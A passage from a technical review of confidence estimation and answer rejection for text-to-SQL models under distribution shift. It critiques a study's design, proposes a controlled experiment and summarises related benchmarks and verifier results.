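This may not be a fault in the scores, because length and the number of columns may be poor measures of difficulty. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, found that accuracy hardly depended on how many tables a query joined, but was only 28% for queries that needed arithmetic, such as percentages. The plots also leave out correct queries, so they can't show whether confidence falls with accuracy as queries become more complex.

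### A controlled comparison

One of the study's two main limits is that it fitted the rejection rules and calibrators on part of the shifted test data. Logistic regression and both calibrators need labels from that data. The mixture, in its usual form, needs only the scores, but these also came from the target data, so none of the results show how a detector fitted on source data alone would perform. This makes the heavy losses on PAUQ more striking, because they occurred even though the rules were fitted to data with the same shift.

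The second limit is that the test sets differ in much more than the kind of shift. EHRSQL has different questions, different databases and a different kind of error, and T5-3B's error rate ranges from 26% on new templates to 72% on longer queries. None of the four test sets is an unshifted control, such as a random split of PAUQ, so we can't tell how many correct queries the detector would have lost without any shift.

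A better experiment would keep the test questions fixed and change the training data. Researchers could choose one set of fairly long test queries and train four models on the same number of examples:

1. a control model, with other questions about the same databases and templates
2. a model with no questions about the test databases
3. a model with none of the test templates
4. a model with no queries as long as the test queries.

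Each question would then resemble one model's training data and differ from the others' in a known way. The fourth training set would also lack nearly all the test templates, because a query's template largely determines its length. The fourth model's results should therefore be compared with the third model's as well as the control's.

Researchers could make a question unanswerable by deleting a database column that the correct query needs. The question's wording would stay the same, so a detector could not use its form to tell that it is unanswerable.

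Researchers should fit each rejection rule twice, once on source data and once on a labelled target sample, to measure how much the target labels help. They can directly compare the share of errors caught and the share of correct queries rejected across models, but they should recalculate the error rate among accepted answers as if every model had the same overall error rate. They should also repeat the experiment with other databases and templates.

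### An earlier benchmark of code models

An earlier benchmark, *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also covered three shifts. It tested one model, CodeLlama 7B, on Java code from later releases of the same projects, from other projects, or from other programmers, with three levels of severity for each shift. Under this report's definitions, all three are domain shifts.

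The shift that reduced performance most depended on the task. When the model filled in a missing token, its F1 score fell from the unshifted data by 4.4 points on the latest release, 3.3 on the most distant project and 2.3 with the most distant programmer. When it named a function, the drops were about 1 point for the release, 7 for the project and 6 for the programmer. The mix of tokens changed far more between projects than between releases, so the size of the input change did not predict the loss in accuracy.

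Li and colleagues also compared methods for estimating uncertainty. Ensembles had the highest average F1 in most comparisons but took about 50 times as long to run as the plain model. They improved calibration only slightly, less than temperature scaling and dropout did. Another method makes small random changes to the model and counts how often its answer changes. It was very good at detecting shifted code but poor at detecting errors. The model dates from 2023, so these rankings may not hold for current models.

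### Later studies of rejection in text-to-SQL

Richardson's 2026 preprint isolates the effect of new databases better than Somov and Tutubalina do. Using 800 questions about large databases from the BIRD dataset, Richardson trained verifiers to predict whether a query is right. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases. When Richardson left one database out of training at a time and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. Larger verifiers and more varied training databases did not close the gap.

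Part of that gap may come from how the figures were averaged. GPT-4o, used as a judge without any training on the task, scored 0.770 over all questions pooled but 0.710 when Richardson averaged the databases' separate scores. As with the tasks in RAGTruth, pooling can raise AUROC when a score distinguishes harder databases from easier ones. The figures for familiar databases appear to be pooled and those for new databases are averages, so this difference could account for around half of the verifiers' drop.

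The judge still beat the trained verifiers on every new database. It also beat the model's own average log-probability, which had a pooled AUROC of 0.669. Combining GPT-4o with a judge from another company raised the pooled AUROC to 0.822, with a calibration error of 0.03. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a 2024 study by Ramachandran and Sarawagi, in which rescaled query probabilities did better than prompts that asked a model to check itself.

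Two studies from October 2026 set their thresholds without labels from the final test data. In one, Song and colleagues trained a small classifier to read an agent's reasoning, queries and results, and fixed every threshold before testing on new question templates from the same hospital database. With GPT-4o and a light penalty for errors, the share of questions answered fell from 84% to 55%, and accuracy on those answers rose from 54% to 69%. These figures imply that the system withheld about 56% of the wrong answers and about 16% of the right ones.

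Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a confidence score from their own company's product on answers from GPT-5.1. The original score combined several checks with weights chosen by judgement, and it withheld 49% of right answers on SPIDER. They designed a replacement from results on BIRD and froze it before collecting any SPIDER answers. The replacement relies mainly on how many of five attempts at a question return the same result. It withheld 8.8% of right answers and raised AUROC from 0.566 to 0.725. But GPT-5.1 was right on 92.6% of the questions, so this was a much easier setting than any of Somov and Tutubalina's.

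Other recent work also uses more than a single entropy score. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026) found that agreement between attempts was the best signal when a model's probabilities are unavailable, and that running the queries added useful information. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) improved on ordinary Platt calibration by scoring the separate clauses of a query.

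All these error rates depend on what counts as a right answer. In Song and colleagues' labelling exercise, 34.6% of the agents' answers were right under exact execution match, but 59.9% were right when a language model accepted equivalent results, such as 90 for 90.0. Venkat and Anjali found that exact matching also rejects 0.83 when the reference is 83%, and that some reference queries are wrong. Some of the "errors" a detector catches under exact matching are therefore right answers in another form. This probably matters less for Somov and Tutubalina's fine-tuned models, which had learned the benchmark's conventions, than for GPT-4.
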